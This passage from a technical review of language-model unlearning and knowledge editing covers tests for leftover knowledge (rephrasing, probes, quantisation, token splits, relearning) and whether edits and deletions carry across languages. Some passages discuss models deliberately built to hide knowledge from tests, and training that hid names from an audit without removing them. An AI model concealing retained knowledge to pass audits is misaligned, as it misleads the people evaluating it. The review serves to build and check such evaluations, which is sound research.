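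REPLACEAPI has three drawbacks. It has to wait for the whole completion before checking it, which is annoying in an editor that shows suggestions as the model writes them. The model can also spoil the correction, as when it changed the inserted `torch.linalg.eig` to `torch.linalg.eigvalsh`. Replacing the name isn't enough if the new function takes different parameters, although He and Xiao found that most replacements keep the same ones.

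For a coding assistant, replacement is still the best place to start. It needs only a list of names, works with models whose weights the developer can't change, and is easy to update when a library changes again. The tool could also check which version of a library a project uses and keep the old function where the project needs it. Changing the weights makes more sense when the developer is releasing the model itself, because other people may run it without the replacement step.

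## Testing for leftover knowledge

Liu and colleagues' coding models mostly stopped writing outdated functions, but a model can stop giving an answer and still hold it in its weights. Ordinary questions can't show whether it does. Five further tests can help, though in each one, finding signs of leftover knowledge is more informative than finding none.

| Test | If it finds leftover knowledge | If it finds none |
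|---|---|---|
| Ask in wordings that the unlearning never used | The model lost only some routes to the fact | The model may suppress the answer in every wording |
| Read the fact from the hidden states | The model still encodes it, unless the reading tool learned it from its own training | A better tool might find it |
| Round the weights to fewer digits | The change to the weights was too small to last | The change was larger but may still only hide the answer |
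| Split the question into different tokens | The change depends on the usual split | Other splits may behave differently |
| Teach the fact again and measure the speed | Earlier learning left a trace, if a model that never had the fact learns it more slowly | Earlier learning left no trace that speeds up this kind of training |

All five tests need a comparison with a model that never learned the fact, because such a model can sometimes produce the answer too. For example, a model whose training data never stated that Starmer was prime minister could infer it from an article about Labour winning the 2024 election under his leadership.

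### New wordings of the same question

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, made this comparison possible by using invented facts. They trained nine models, of 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on four facts to forget later and four to keep. Without the four facts to keep, going back to the original model would have counted as a perfect deletion. They also trained a retraining reference for each model. Five random seeds per model gave 45 combinations, which they call cells. In each cell they ran four or five unlearning methods at four settings each, producing 820 candidate models in total.

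Researchers often judge a candidate by how closely it matches the reference on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung took the candidates that met this standard and tested them on new wordings of the forgotten facts. The loss (the negative log-probability of the right answer) averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts the model had never learned, a gap that makes an answer about 17 times as probable.

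The results depended strongly on the type of method. Gradient ascent, NPO and KL reversion (training the model to match its original predictions on the facts to be forgotten) minimise a loss on particular phrasings. They mostly hid the facts only in those phrasings, and 77–87% of their candidates still showed knowledge of the facts in new wordings. Task-vector subtraction and a learned mask over some of the feed-forward weights act on the weights more directly. They made the model forget the facts in new wordings too, but damaged the facts it was meant to keep.

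The division between loss-based and weight-space methods is more useful than the one Yang and Yeung use in their main argument. They group KL reversion with task-vector subtraction as "restoration" and report that these methods end up about twice as close to the reference as gradient ascent and NPO. But they measured this on the phrasings used in training, which their own results show to be misleading, and KL reversion did badly on new phrasings.

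A developer should therefore set aside several wordings of each test question before unlearning starts and use them only for the final test. Some of these should be in other languages, where an old answer can also survive.

### How many control facts the test needs

Yang and Yeung don't need the retraining reference to test a candidate on new wordings. Instead they use control facts, which are invented facts of the same kind that no model has ever seen. For each fact, deleted or control, they compute

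d = candidate's loss − original model's loss

where the original model is the one from before any invented facts were added. If the deletion worked, d should be about the same for deleted facts as for controls. Suppose unlearning has damaged a model in general, so that d is 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4 for four controls. If d is −1.8, −1.2, −0.9 and 0.2 for the deleted facts, the model still knows something about them. The last of these might look forgotten on its own, since its loss went up, but it went up less than that of any control.

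A rank test then asks how often chance alone would put the deleted facts so low. With four deleted facts and four controls, there are

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

equally likely ways to arrange the two kinds in order. The most extreme result, with all the deleted facts at the bottom, therefore has a probability of 1/70, or 0.014. This would be significant for one candidate at the usual 0.05 level. But each cell had up to 20 candidates, and testing that many makes a false alarm likely. The correction Yang and Yeung use requires the most extreme candidate to reach 0.05/20, or 1 in 400. Seventy orderings can never give a probability that small, so the test excluded none of the 820 candidates, however much they remembered.

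With 16 controls there are 4,845 orderings, and the same test excluded 498 candidates.

| Deleted facts | Controls | Orderings | Smallest possible p-value | Enough for 20 candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.0143 | No |
| 4 | 8 | 495 | 0.0020 | Yes |
| 6 | 6 | 924 | 0.0011 | Yes |
| 4 | 16 | 4,845 | 0.0002 | Yes |

Controls are easier to add than deleted facts, because the model only has to score them, whereas deleting more facts changes the unlearning itself. The same rule works for a single outdated fact and a single candidate. One deleted fact and n controls have n + 1 orderings, so the test needs at least 19 controls to reach a p-value of 0.05. This is the minimum for the test to detect anything, and a reliable test needs more.

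### Why passing is not proof of deletion

Passing the rank test means only that the test found no clear sign of leftover knowledge. Among the 322 candidates that passed, the typical gap between deleted and control facts was still 1.93 nats. Yang and Yeung retrained some references several times and found that two retrainings typically differed by up to 0.93 nats on a given fact. Only 28% of the candidates that passed could be shown to be within 0.93 nats of the never-learned level.

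Yang and Yeung also tested models they had built to hide knowledge. In all 45 cells, the rank test correctly rejected the model that had not unlearned anything, and it accepted the retraining reference in 44. One of the hiding models kept all its knowledge but had a fixed penalty on the scores of the answers it was supposed to forget. The rank test accepted it in 28 cells, and the full set of tests that only run the model, without training it further, accepted it in 12. Yang and Yeung point out that relearning would expose this model, because it has nothing to relearn.

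Fixed pass marks caused the opposite problem. Yang and Yeung first required every candidate to keep its loss on the retained facts, and a measure of collateral damage, below 0.5 nats. Only three of the 820 candidates met all the requirements, and the retraining reference met them in only one cell. Even the model before unlearning failed the mark for retained facts in 41 cells. When they then set the marks relative to the reference, 38 candidates passed. Of these, 29 came from the Qwen family, where retraining was noisiest and the allowance therefore largest. When they applied the strictest allowance to every family, four candidates passed.

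Control facts also have to be as easy to guess as the deleted ones. On TOFU, a model that never saw the deleted authors can guess a lot from the style of the other answers. Its loss was about 0.5 to 2 nats on the deleted questions, compared with about 8 on the new control questions. The rank test therefore rejected every candidate, and would have rejected even a perfect deletion. Starmer's premiership would raise the same problem, because so many articles imply it, while controls about invented officials would be much harder to guess.

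A test for leftover knowledge is worth checking on models with known histories before use. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for 13 measures of unlearning in models that handle both images and text. It examined whether each measure could distinguish models that had seen the target knowledge from models that had not, and whether the measure stayed reliable after rounding and relearning. A statistical test like the one used for TOFU's forget quality did best on the first check but less well on the second. BLEU, a simple count of overlapping words and phrases, had the best overall score.

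### Recoverable or destructive

Yang and Yeung's few successes fit an earlier finding in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025). After unlearning, models often gave wrong answers because the important words in a question no longer had much influence. Zhang, Qian and colleagues measured each word's influence by removing it and checking how much less probable the answer became. They tested six methods on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each with two different retain losses, and task-vector subtraction and RMU on their own.

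The models often still had the knowledge. With their weights unchanged, prompts that stressed those words recovered an average of about half the forgotten answers about news articles and 31% of those about books. For news, the rate ranged from 9.5% for RMU to 83.3% for task-vector subtraction, which had also failed to remove news articles in Fan and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues tried several sets of words per question, so some of the recovered answers may have been lucky guesses. Testing a model that had never read the articles, with the same number of attempts per question, would show how many.

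Stronger unlearning avoided this but damaged the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to penalising every token in the forget set. A sentence that names Starmer as prime minister also contains "the" and "is", which the model must still predict in other text. They conclude that current methods either leave knowledge recoverable or destroy general ability, with a narrow and unstable range between the two. The 4 to 38 candidates that passed Yang and Yeung's relative marks suggest that this range exists but is small.

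### Reading the fact from internal states

A model may encode a fact in its hidden states even when no question brings it out. This is possible because different hidden states can produce the same output. A model computes the scores for all possible next tokens as Wh + b, where h is the final hidden state. If moving h in some direction adds 3 to every token's score, the probabilities don't change, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Any information the model stores along that direction therefore has no effect on the output.

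Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, use this argument to prove that a model can retain a fact that never appears in its output. To test whether this happens in real models, they trained a new output layer on the hidden states at each layer of an unlearned model, using 80% of the forget set's questions for training and the other 20% for testing. When asked for the year of a party mentioned in a news article, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004. The new output layer, applied to a hidden state three layers before the end, gave the correct year, 2005. RMU had done well in earlier studies that used linear probes to choose between a few given answers, but the new output layer, which could generate free text, recovered much of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

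These results probably overstate how much the models retained. The training and test data were split by question, so the new layer could learn about an author from one question and use that to answer another. The main comparisons also don't include a model retrained without the facts, which would show how much a new layer can extract from a model that never learned them.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, do include a reference. They train two linear probes to tell whether a text belongs to the forget set, one on the original model's hidden states and one on the unlearned model's, with a penalty when the two disagree. The information about membership in the original model divides into two parts:

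original model's information = information removed + information still shared with the unlearned model

The shared part, measured in bits, is the leftover knowledge. It can't exceed 1 bit when the forget set makes up half of the texts. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 in the retrained model. It also correlated with how often attacks recovered the deleted material, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning attacks.

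The exact amounts are doubtful. Every method started from the same original model, so the two parts should add up to the same total, but for Llama they add up to 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 with RMU. The probes also detect only whether a text was in the forget set. A high score would show that the model still treats articles about Starmer's premiership as familiar, but not that it could name him.

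Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, look for a deleted author's name in the model's hidden states. They ask questions that point to the author without naming them, and keep those for which the model doesn't produce the name. They then translate hidden states from the middle and later layers into words and check whether part of the name is among the ten strongest. On their scale, a retrained model scores 0 and the original model scores 1. They tested 398 publicly released models that had unlearned TOFU authors, and 85% scored above the retrained model (73% significantly so). Many of the 398 models used the same methods with different settings, so the 85% describes the collection more than the best each method can do.

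The two audits disagree about which methods work.

| Method | Leftover information in Llama (Goel and colleagues) | Median access to the name (Song and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.32 bits | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.26 bits | 0.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 bits | 0.62 |
| RMU | 0.08 bits | 0.88 |

RMU leaves the least leftover knowledge in one audit and the most in the other. This may be because the studies used different models and settings, but RMU's random vector may also make a linear probe fail without removing the name from later layers. A single internal test is therefore not enough to rely on.

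Song and colleagues' score predicted how quickly and how fully a model's deleted knowledge would return under further training, but not which facts would return. It can therefore help in choosing between unlearned models, but it can't show that a particular outdated drug dose won't return.

They also tried using the score as a training target. The score fell, but more knowledge came back after relearning, which suggests that training had only hidden the names from the audit. Reisizadeh and colleagues got better results by training a model against probes that kept adapting to it. After relearning on MUSE News, their model scored 26.8 for copying deleted articles, compared with 39.5 for the next best method. On TOFU, it only matched NPO. An adapting probe is presumably harder to evade than a fixed one, but testers should still use an audit that played no part in the model's training.

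### Rounding the weights

Developers often store a finished model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which is called quantisation. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, and an 8-bit weight can have 256. Suppose the 4-bit values are 0.01 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.032 to 0.034. Both round to 0.03, so the change disappears. The 8-bit values are about 0.0006 apart, so the two weights stay different.

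*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains how quantisation can undo unlearning. Methods that protect the retain set make small changes to many weights. If rounding erases most of these changes, the quantised model is practically the original, and the deleted knowledge returns. The changes mostly survive at 8 bits. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, also found that typical updates were too small to cross the rounding thresholds, and that models unlearned with existing methods recovered almost all the forgotten knowledge at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) adds that the forgetting often depends on a few sensitive directions in the weights, where even slight rounding can undo it.

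Some newer methods avoid this recovery. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept memorisation of deleted news and books low at 4-bit precision. Mishra and Mehreen report that forgetting also persisted at 4 bits with their method, which makes the scores for each forgotten example differ from the original model's by a minimum margin.

These findings are compatible because the failures mostly involve established methods that make small updates, such as NPO with a retain loss, while the successes come from new methods tested by their own designers. Whether deleted knowledge returns therefore depends on the method and the size of its update, so a developer has to test each model at every precision people will use. For a model with public weights, that includes 4-bit precision, because anyone can quantise it.

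This test has an advantage over relearning, because rounding the weights can't add information about the fact. If a model that answered "I don't know" names the withdrawn dose again at 4 bits, the dose must have been in the weights. If the dose doesn't return, the update was large enough to survive rounding, but it may still only hide the answer.

### Splitting the question into different tokens

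Software normally splits a text into tokens in one fixed way, although other splits are possible. Locate-and-edit methods calculate their change from the usual split. ROME, for example, uses the key at the last token of the subject's name, and a different split can produce a different key that the edit barely affects.

In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models with six editing and unlearning techniques. On average, 38.6% of the alternative splits brought back the original answer. The main tests excluded fine-tuning methods. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning suppressed the original answer better under unusual splits, but its side effects on other facts were 5.2 times as large.

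How much this matters depends on the fact being removed. Users of a chat service normally can't choose the split, and someone who does so with a downloaded model won't be harmed by seeing the name of a former prime minister. But a 38.6% failure rate would be unacceptable for a deleted home address.

### How fast does the model relearn?

Many studies of unlearning train the model briefly on related text and report that the deleted knowledge came back. This alone doesn't show that the knowledge had remained in the model, because any working model can learn a fact from text that states it. In Zhou's *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), a model needed only about four updates to give a new, invented fact a probability of 90% among eight possible answers.

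The training can teach a model more than it originally knew. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the deleted news articles. The SimNPO model's copying score rose from 13.9 to 78.9, above the original model's 56.3, so some of what it seemed to recover must have been new.

Text that doesn't contain the fact can also help a model answer correctly. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. It then did better on questions about the others, although it had never read about them, so the benchmark must contain patterns that help a model guess.

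Prompts can also supply answers to the test questions. Feng and colleagues considered a test that uses a computer-optimised prompt of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of about 32,000. Such a prompt can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Encoding the correct answers to 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions takes roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits, so the prompt has room for them. In an experiment on a model that had unlearned nothing, an optimised prompt raised the score from 39.9% to 53.8%. Feng and colleagues recommend tests that add as little information as possible.

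A fair relearning test gives the same training to the model being tested and to one that never learned the fact, then compares how quickly they learn it. Zhou did this for individual facts, using 576 invented ones and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One version of the model learned each fact, a control version saw the same names and answers but never together, and a third learned a wrong answer to the same question. Zhou then trained all three on a stream of unrelated facts until they had partly forgotten what they had learned, and then taught them the right answer.

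Zhou measured learning speed by the gain in the log-odds of the right answer, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability. The gain after u updates is L(u) − L(0), averaged over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. Subtracting L(0) keeps a higher starting point from counting as faster learning. The facts the model had once learned gained 0.177 nats more than the controls, which saved about 0.69 of an update, or 18% of the roughly four that a new fact needs. The version with the wrong answer showed no advantage over the control, so there was no sign that practice with the question alone explains the saving. Practice may still have contributed, because the wrong answer could have slowed relearning and hidden its effect.

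The saving is small, and Zhou needed 192 test facts and three training runs to measure it. This test therefore suits batches of deletions, since timing how fast a model relearns one fact, such as Starmer's premiership, would reveal very little. Zhou's models also forgot through ordinary training, so the saving could be quite different after deliberate unlearning.

Retraining models on the forget set can reveal differences between them that output tests would miss. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), a model trained to copy the outputs of a reference model that had never seen the forget set matched those outputs very closely. When both models were then trained on the forget set, the copy learned it significantly faster.

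The choice of training text also affects the result. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with the same sentence structure as the deleted material restored nearly all of it after about 24 steps, while text in the format of the test questions restored much less. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) found that training on the deleted subject exposes different weaknesses from training on unrelated subjects. A developer should try several kinds of text, including the ordinary fine-tuning planned for the model, and train the comparison model on the same text each time.

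Random variation between training runs limits all these comparisons. Zhou had planned to treat two models as equivalent if a standard measure of distance between their answers was below 0.03. But models with the same training history and different random seeds were 0.040 apart, so even they would have failed. Before setting a pass mark for deletion, researchers should train the comparison model several times and measure how much the copies differ.

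## Whether a change in one language reaches the others

Suppose a developer edits a model in English so that it names Andy Burnham as Britain's prime minister, and someone then asks it in Hindi who holds that office. If the model keeps one store of facts for all languages, which researchers call an interlingua, the Hindi answer should change too, and deleting a fact in English should remove it in every language. If each language has a partly separate store, the Hindi answer may not change, and anyone who asks in Hindi can still get a fact that was deleted in English.

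A mixture is also possible. The middle layers could hold facts in a form that all languages share, while the early layers process text in each language and the last layers produce words in that language. A change to the shared layers would then affect every language, while a change to the layers that produce English words would affect only English. Most of the evidence fits this mixture.

### English edits tested in other languages

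*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests edits made to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The tests cover English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, using translated versions of ZsRE and CounterFact. An edit succeeded if the new answer became more probable than the old one. The clearest results come from AlphaEdit on Llama with CounterFact. The last two columns show how far the edit moved the log-ratio of the new answer to the old one, in nats.

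| Tested in | Success of English edit | Shift from English edit | Shift from an edit in the tested language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0% | 7.86 | 7.86 |
| German | 89.6% | 4.63 | 2.08 |
| Hindi | 58.7% | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Urdu | 54.1% | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Chinese | 57.9% | 0.16 | 1.19 |

The shifts show that the English edit barely affected Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The success rates for these languages look like partial transfer but are less informative, because a model that knows neither answer in Urdu, for example, will favour the new one about half the time. Edits made directly in the three languages were also weak, so some of the problem lies in editing them at all, rather than in transfer from English.

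The results for Gemma were different. With AlphaEdit on CounterFact, an English edit moved the answers in each of the other four languages by 6.1 to 12.6 nats, more than an edit made in that language did. On ZsRE, the English edits hardly worked even in English. Whether an edit transfers therefore depends on the model and the test facts as well as the language.

### Two reasons an edit might not carry over

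Verma and colleagues trace the failures first to the overlap between different languages' keys, which determines how far a ROME edit spreads. At layer 20 of Llama, the overlap with the English key averaged 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu. A question in Hindi therefore gets only about 2.5% of the change written for English.

That change may also point in the wrong direction. Let r be the change in output that an English edit writes, and s the change that a Hindi edit would write. We can split s into a part along r and a part at right angles to it:

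s = γr + s⊥

If α is the overlap, the English edit delivers αr, and the squared gap relative to the size of r is

(γ − α)² + ‖s⊥‖² / ‖r‖²

For Hindi, the average values give (0.231 − 0.025)² + 0.901², or 0.042 + 0.812. About 95% of the gap comes from the part at right angles to the English change, which scaling that change cannot supply. Choosing the best of seven layers for each fact left most of this part in place. Verma and colleagues also could not predict s from r, as their best predictor explained less than 4% of the variation in s.

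Two findings count against this explanation. First, two English wordings of the same fact also required very different changes, with an orthogonal component of 0.72 on a set of 21 facts, compared with 0.94 for Hindi. Yet English edits usually carry over to English rephrasings, presumably because several different changes can lead to the same answer. Second, the size of the difference between languages was only weakly correlated with how much worse an English edit did than one made in the tested language (correlations of 0.11 to 0.22).

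An experiment with retraining raises further doubts about the explanation. Verma and colleagues trained Llama to give translations of the same fact similar hidden states, then edited it with ROME. For Hindi, the overlap rose from 0.025 to 0.618, but the success rate rose only from 49.6% to 50.2%. The success rate rose from 46.7% to 59.2% for Urdu and from 33.6% to 39.5% for Chinese, but fell from 72.6% to 61.2% for German. If we put the published averages into the formula, the gap grew in the three languages where success improved and shrank slightly in German, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The retraining also lowered scores on a test of language understanding by 4 to 8 points.

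The ROME edits were a poor basis for this analysis because they succeeded in only 50.8% of the English CounterFact tests, far below the rates in other studies. The measurements do show that an English edit can have almost no effect in languages distant from English, but the cause is uncertain. For now, a developer should supply the new answer in each language instead of relying on an English edit to carry over.

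### X-KDE: teaching a model to use an edit across languages

*Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) avoids the geometry by leaving the fact's weights alone. Its method, X-KDE, stores edits outside the model and puts the relevant one in the prompt. Two stages of training prepare the model to use it:

1. The model trains on examples that combine an edit in one language with a question and answer in another. Some questions depend on the edit, and others are unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore it.
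2. The model trains on pairs of answers, in which the preferred one is correct and in the language of the question. The other has a flaw, such as being in the language of the edit.

The second stage adds a term like CURE's to the ordinary training loss, but it compares the answers' odds, p/(1 − p), instead of their average log-probabilities:

−log σ(log(odds of the preferred answer / odds of the flawed answer))

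Wu and colleagues edited Llama-2-7b-chat in English, asked it questions in Chinese, and scored its answers by their word overlap with the right answers. Portability covers questions that require the model to apply the edited fact.

| English edit, Chinese question | Edited question | Portability |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| MEMIT | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| IKE (examples in the prompt) | 67.8 | 59.0 |
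| LTE (similar training, without the cross-language data) | 76.9 | 67.5 |
| X-KDE | 94.8 | 77.4 |

X-KDE averaged 90.2 on the edited questions across twelve languages, including English, while LTE averaged 79.4. The largest gain was in Thai, from 62.0 to 89.7.

Some of the improvement probably comes from Llama-2 learning to answer in Chinese at all. Its score on a Chinese commonsense test rose from 4.7 to 45.1 after the training, while its score on the English version fell from 64.2 to 59.5. A recent multilingual model would have less to gain. Most of the improvement also came from the first stage, which raised the average score for English edits from 62.4 to 88.1. The second stage raised it to 91.0, partly by correcting the form of answers, such as adding the Chinese character for "year" after "2006".

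X-KDE is a way to make retrieval work across languages. Like other retrieval methods, it leaves the old fact in the weights, so it isn't suited to deleting facts.

### Which deletions cross languages

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) compared seven unlearning methods on translations of TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They used English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, plus Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. After deleting 10% of the authors in one language, they tested the model in the others and counted a forget quality above 0.1 as success.

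Only their own method, UNLEARN, passed in a language other than the one it was applied in. It compares the weight changes from learning the target facts with those from learning unrelated tasks, finds the directions specific to the target facts, and projects them out of the weights. The table gives its forget quality on Llama 3.

| Deleted in | English | Spanish | Hindi | Hindi in Latin letters |
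|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.040 | 0.174 |
| Spanish | 0.182 | 0.271 | 0.0001 | 0.035 |
| Hindi | 0.002 | 0.00004 | 0.154 | 0.090 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.112 | 0.072 | 0.153 | 0.187 |

Deletions carried over easily between English and Spanish. Deletions made in English failed the test for transfer to Hindi in its usual Devanagari script but passed it for Hindi written in Latin letters, so the script matters as well as the language.

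Lizzo and Heck describe forget quality as a comparison with the original model, but the near-zero scores they report for that model only make sense if the comparison was with a model that never learned the facts. On that measure, the other methods' low scores can mean either that the model still has the facts or that unlearning has wrecked its answers. Deleting facts from Llama 3 in English cut its utility in Spanish from 0.59 to below 0.10 with five of the seven methods. These models had mostly stopped working in Spanish, so their low forget quality is weak evidence of whether the facts survived.

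Deleting knowledge in several languages at once helped with the hardest cases. When Lizzo and Heck applied UNLEARN to Llama 4 in every language version except ordinary Hindi, forget quality in Hindi was 0.123, compared with at most 0.085 from any one of those versions alone. But for Spanish in the multilingual model Aya-23, the combination gave a forget quality of 0.165, lower than the 0.248 from English alone.

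They also separated the directions shared by all languages from those specific to each one. Removing the shared directions deleted the facts in every language, while removing one language's own directions mostly affected that language. This is the most direct evidence that some changes reach other languages and others mostly don't, although it comes from one method and one benchmark.

### Deletion that mostly hides the answer

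In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) separately varied the languages they used to teach a model facts, delete them and ask about them. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about the TOFU authors in one of five languages, then trained it, in the same language or another, to answer "I don't know" to questions about 1% of them. A separate model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. The table shows how the score changed when they asked questions in the language used for teaching.

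| Taught in (score before deletion) | Deleted in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (93) | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese (82) | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German (90) | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian (95) | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish (99) | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Deletion worked well only in the language in which the facts were taught. Deleting facts in English had the largest effect on those taught in German and Turkish, which share a script with English, but had no effect on those taught in Chinese.

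The model could answer few questions in languages it hadn't been taught in, scoring only 4 to 16 before deletion, so we can learn little from a further drop there. Often it had the knowledge but couldn't express it. When Xiang and colleagues asked about English-taught facts in German and told the model to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points. English questions may therefore reach facts that the model can't state in English, which would explain why deletion in English cut the score for Turkish-taught facts by 55 points although the model could answer only 11% of them in English.

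Xiang and colleagues compared hidden states before and after deletion and found that the early and middle layers had changed little and the later ones much more. To try to undo the change, they had another copy of the model unlearn different authors, measured the average shift in its hidden states on English questions, and subtracted that shift from the original unlearned model's hidden states as it answered. This recovered about 50% of the lost score in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B. It also worked to some extent in the other languages.

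The shift came from other authors, so it couldn't have supplied the deleted facts, which must still have been in the weights. The percentages are upper limits because Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength of the correction on the forget set. Training a model to say "I don't know" is also easy to reverse, but they saw the same pattern with gradient ascent and NPO.

### The same test in 174 languages and scripts

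*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) extends the test from a few large languages to 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of them with little available text, to find how many still give access to a deleted fact. Its benchmark draws on TOFU and a second set of stories and biographies. Skow and colleagues taught three small models the facts separately in each of 27 languages and trained a retraining reference for each. They then deleted facts with three methods, stopping each run once it had removed at least 95% of the excess probability in the training language. Without that rule, a method could seem to transfer well simply because it had done more damage.

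They call each pairing of a question language with an answer language a route. For each route, they calculate how much access remains:

R = (p after unlearning − p in the reference) / (p before unlearning − p in the reference)

Here p is the average per-token probability of the correct answer. If p was 0.45 before deletion, 0.20 afterwards and 0.05 in the reference, R is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.45 − 0.05) = 0.375, so 37.5% of the access remains.

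| Removed after deletion in one language | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer in that language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Question in another language, same answer language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Question and answer both in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

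Skow and colleagues state that fewer than 20% of alternative routes closed as fully as the one used for deletion. In the table, however, only RMU is below 20% at the 90% mark, so the overall statement may rest on a stricter standard. Gradient difference looks much better, but its 110.5% means that it pushed answers below the level of a model that never learned the facts, so some of its apparent transfer may be general damage.

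Changing only the script of a question can recover a deleted fact. In one example, Skow and colleagues deleted a fact using Hindi questions in Latin letters, with the answers in ordinary Hindi script. The probability of the answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the Latin-letter question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in Hindi script. This conflicts with UNLEARN's results, where deletion in Latin-letter Hindi also worked in ordinary Hindi. UNLEARN's projection may remove knowledge more deeply than the methods in the larger benchmark, but the two tests also scored forgetting differently.

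### Why learning can transfer when forgetting doesn't

In the 174-language benchmark, teaching a fact in one language raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 in that language. The probability rose by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both the question and the answer were. Languages that gained more from the teaching generally lost more when the fact was deleted, but much of the access can remain even after a large loss. In the example with R, the probability fell by 0.25 and more than a third of the access remained.

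Learning and forgetting also require different changes to the model. To learn a new fact, a model has to store it somewhere, and if it stores it in the layers that languages share, other languages can use it without further training. To forget the fact in English, the model only has to stop producing the answer in English. Training stops once the English loss is low enough, and a change to the last layers can achieve that while the shared layers keep the fact. Deleting the fact from the model requires blocking every way the model can retrieve it.

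### Choosing languages and checking the result

For a replacement such as Starmer to Burnham, the safest approach is to write the new answer in every language that users need and test each one. Deletion is harder, because Skow and colleagues found that deleting in all languages did more damage to facts the model should have kept. The following procedure works with a smaller set:

1. List the languages and scripts that users write in, including informal ones such as Hindi in Latin letters. Ask the unchanged model the test questions in each. If it couldn't name Starmer in Urdu before the deletion, its failure to do so afterwards proves nothing.
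2. Choose about three languages for the deletion. Include the one in which the training data most often states the fact, which for the British premiership is English. Choose the others to cover different scripts and language families.
3. Hold out several languages for testing, and don't use them to decide when to stop training. Include some that are distant from the chosen ones. Russian and Chinese were among the hardest in the 174-language benchmark.
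4. Ask each held-out question twice, once with the answer in the same language and once with the answer in English.
5. Ask about facts the model should have kept, in the same languages, and compare the results with a retraining reference or with control facts.

The choice of languages in the second step matters. Skow and colleagues tried every set of three from groups of six languages. In one group with several less-resourced languages, the best set left 34% of Qwen's access in the other three languages, while the worst left 66%. Combining the three languages that worked best individually wasn't reliable.

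Their method for choosing languages, COVER, starts from harmless sentences and their translations. For each pair of languages, it measures how much closer the model's hidden state for a sentence is to its translation's than to that of the most similar unrelated sentence. A good set of languages gives every held-out language at least one close partner. COVER also learns from the results of earlier deletions. Compared with the average set, it reduced the remaining access by 7.8% to 27.3% on new TOFU requests, but by at most 6.1% on real news articles. Even with COVER, the models still gave about a quarter of the deleted answers in full across all six languages, so good selection can't replace the held-out tests.

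Those tests have to score the meaning of an answer, whatever language it is in. A search for "Keir Starmer" would miss "基尔·斯塔默", his name in Chinese. If a model starts replying to Chinese questions in English, the probability of the Chinese name also falls, although the model still gives the fact. In one of the Llama tests by Skow and colleagues, 13% of answers mixed languages and 9% were gibberish.

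| What the model does in a held-out language | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| Gives the old answer in any language or script | The deletion failed |
| Refuses, but gives the old answer when told to reply in English | The fact remains, and only one way of expressing it is blocked |
| Writes gibberish, or also fails on facts it should have kept | The model has lost ability in that language, so the test is inconclusive |
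| Matches the reference in both answer languages and keeps the other facts | The deletion may have worked, and the tests for leftover knowledge come next |

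## Whether forgetting first makes new learning easier

Some researchers delete old knowledge to make new learning easier. If old knowledge interferes with new learning (negative transfer), a model might learn about Burnham's premiership more easily after forgetting Starmer's. Models trained this way have done better on new facts, tasks and languages, but most of the gains are modest, and it is often unclear whether forgetting caused them.

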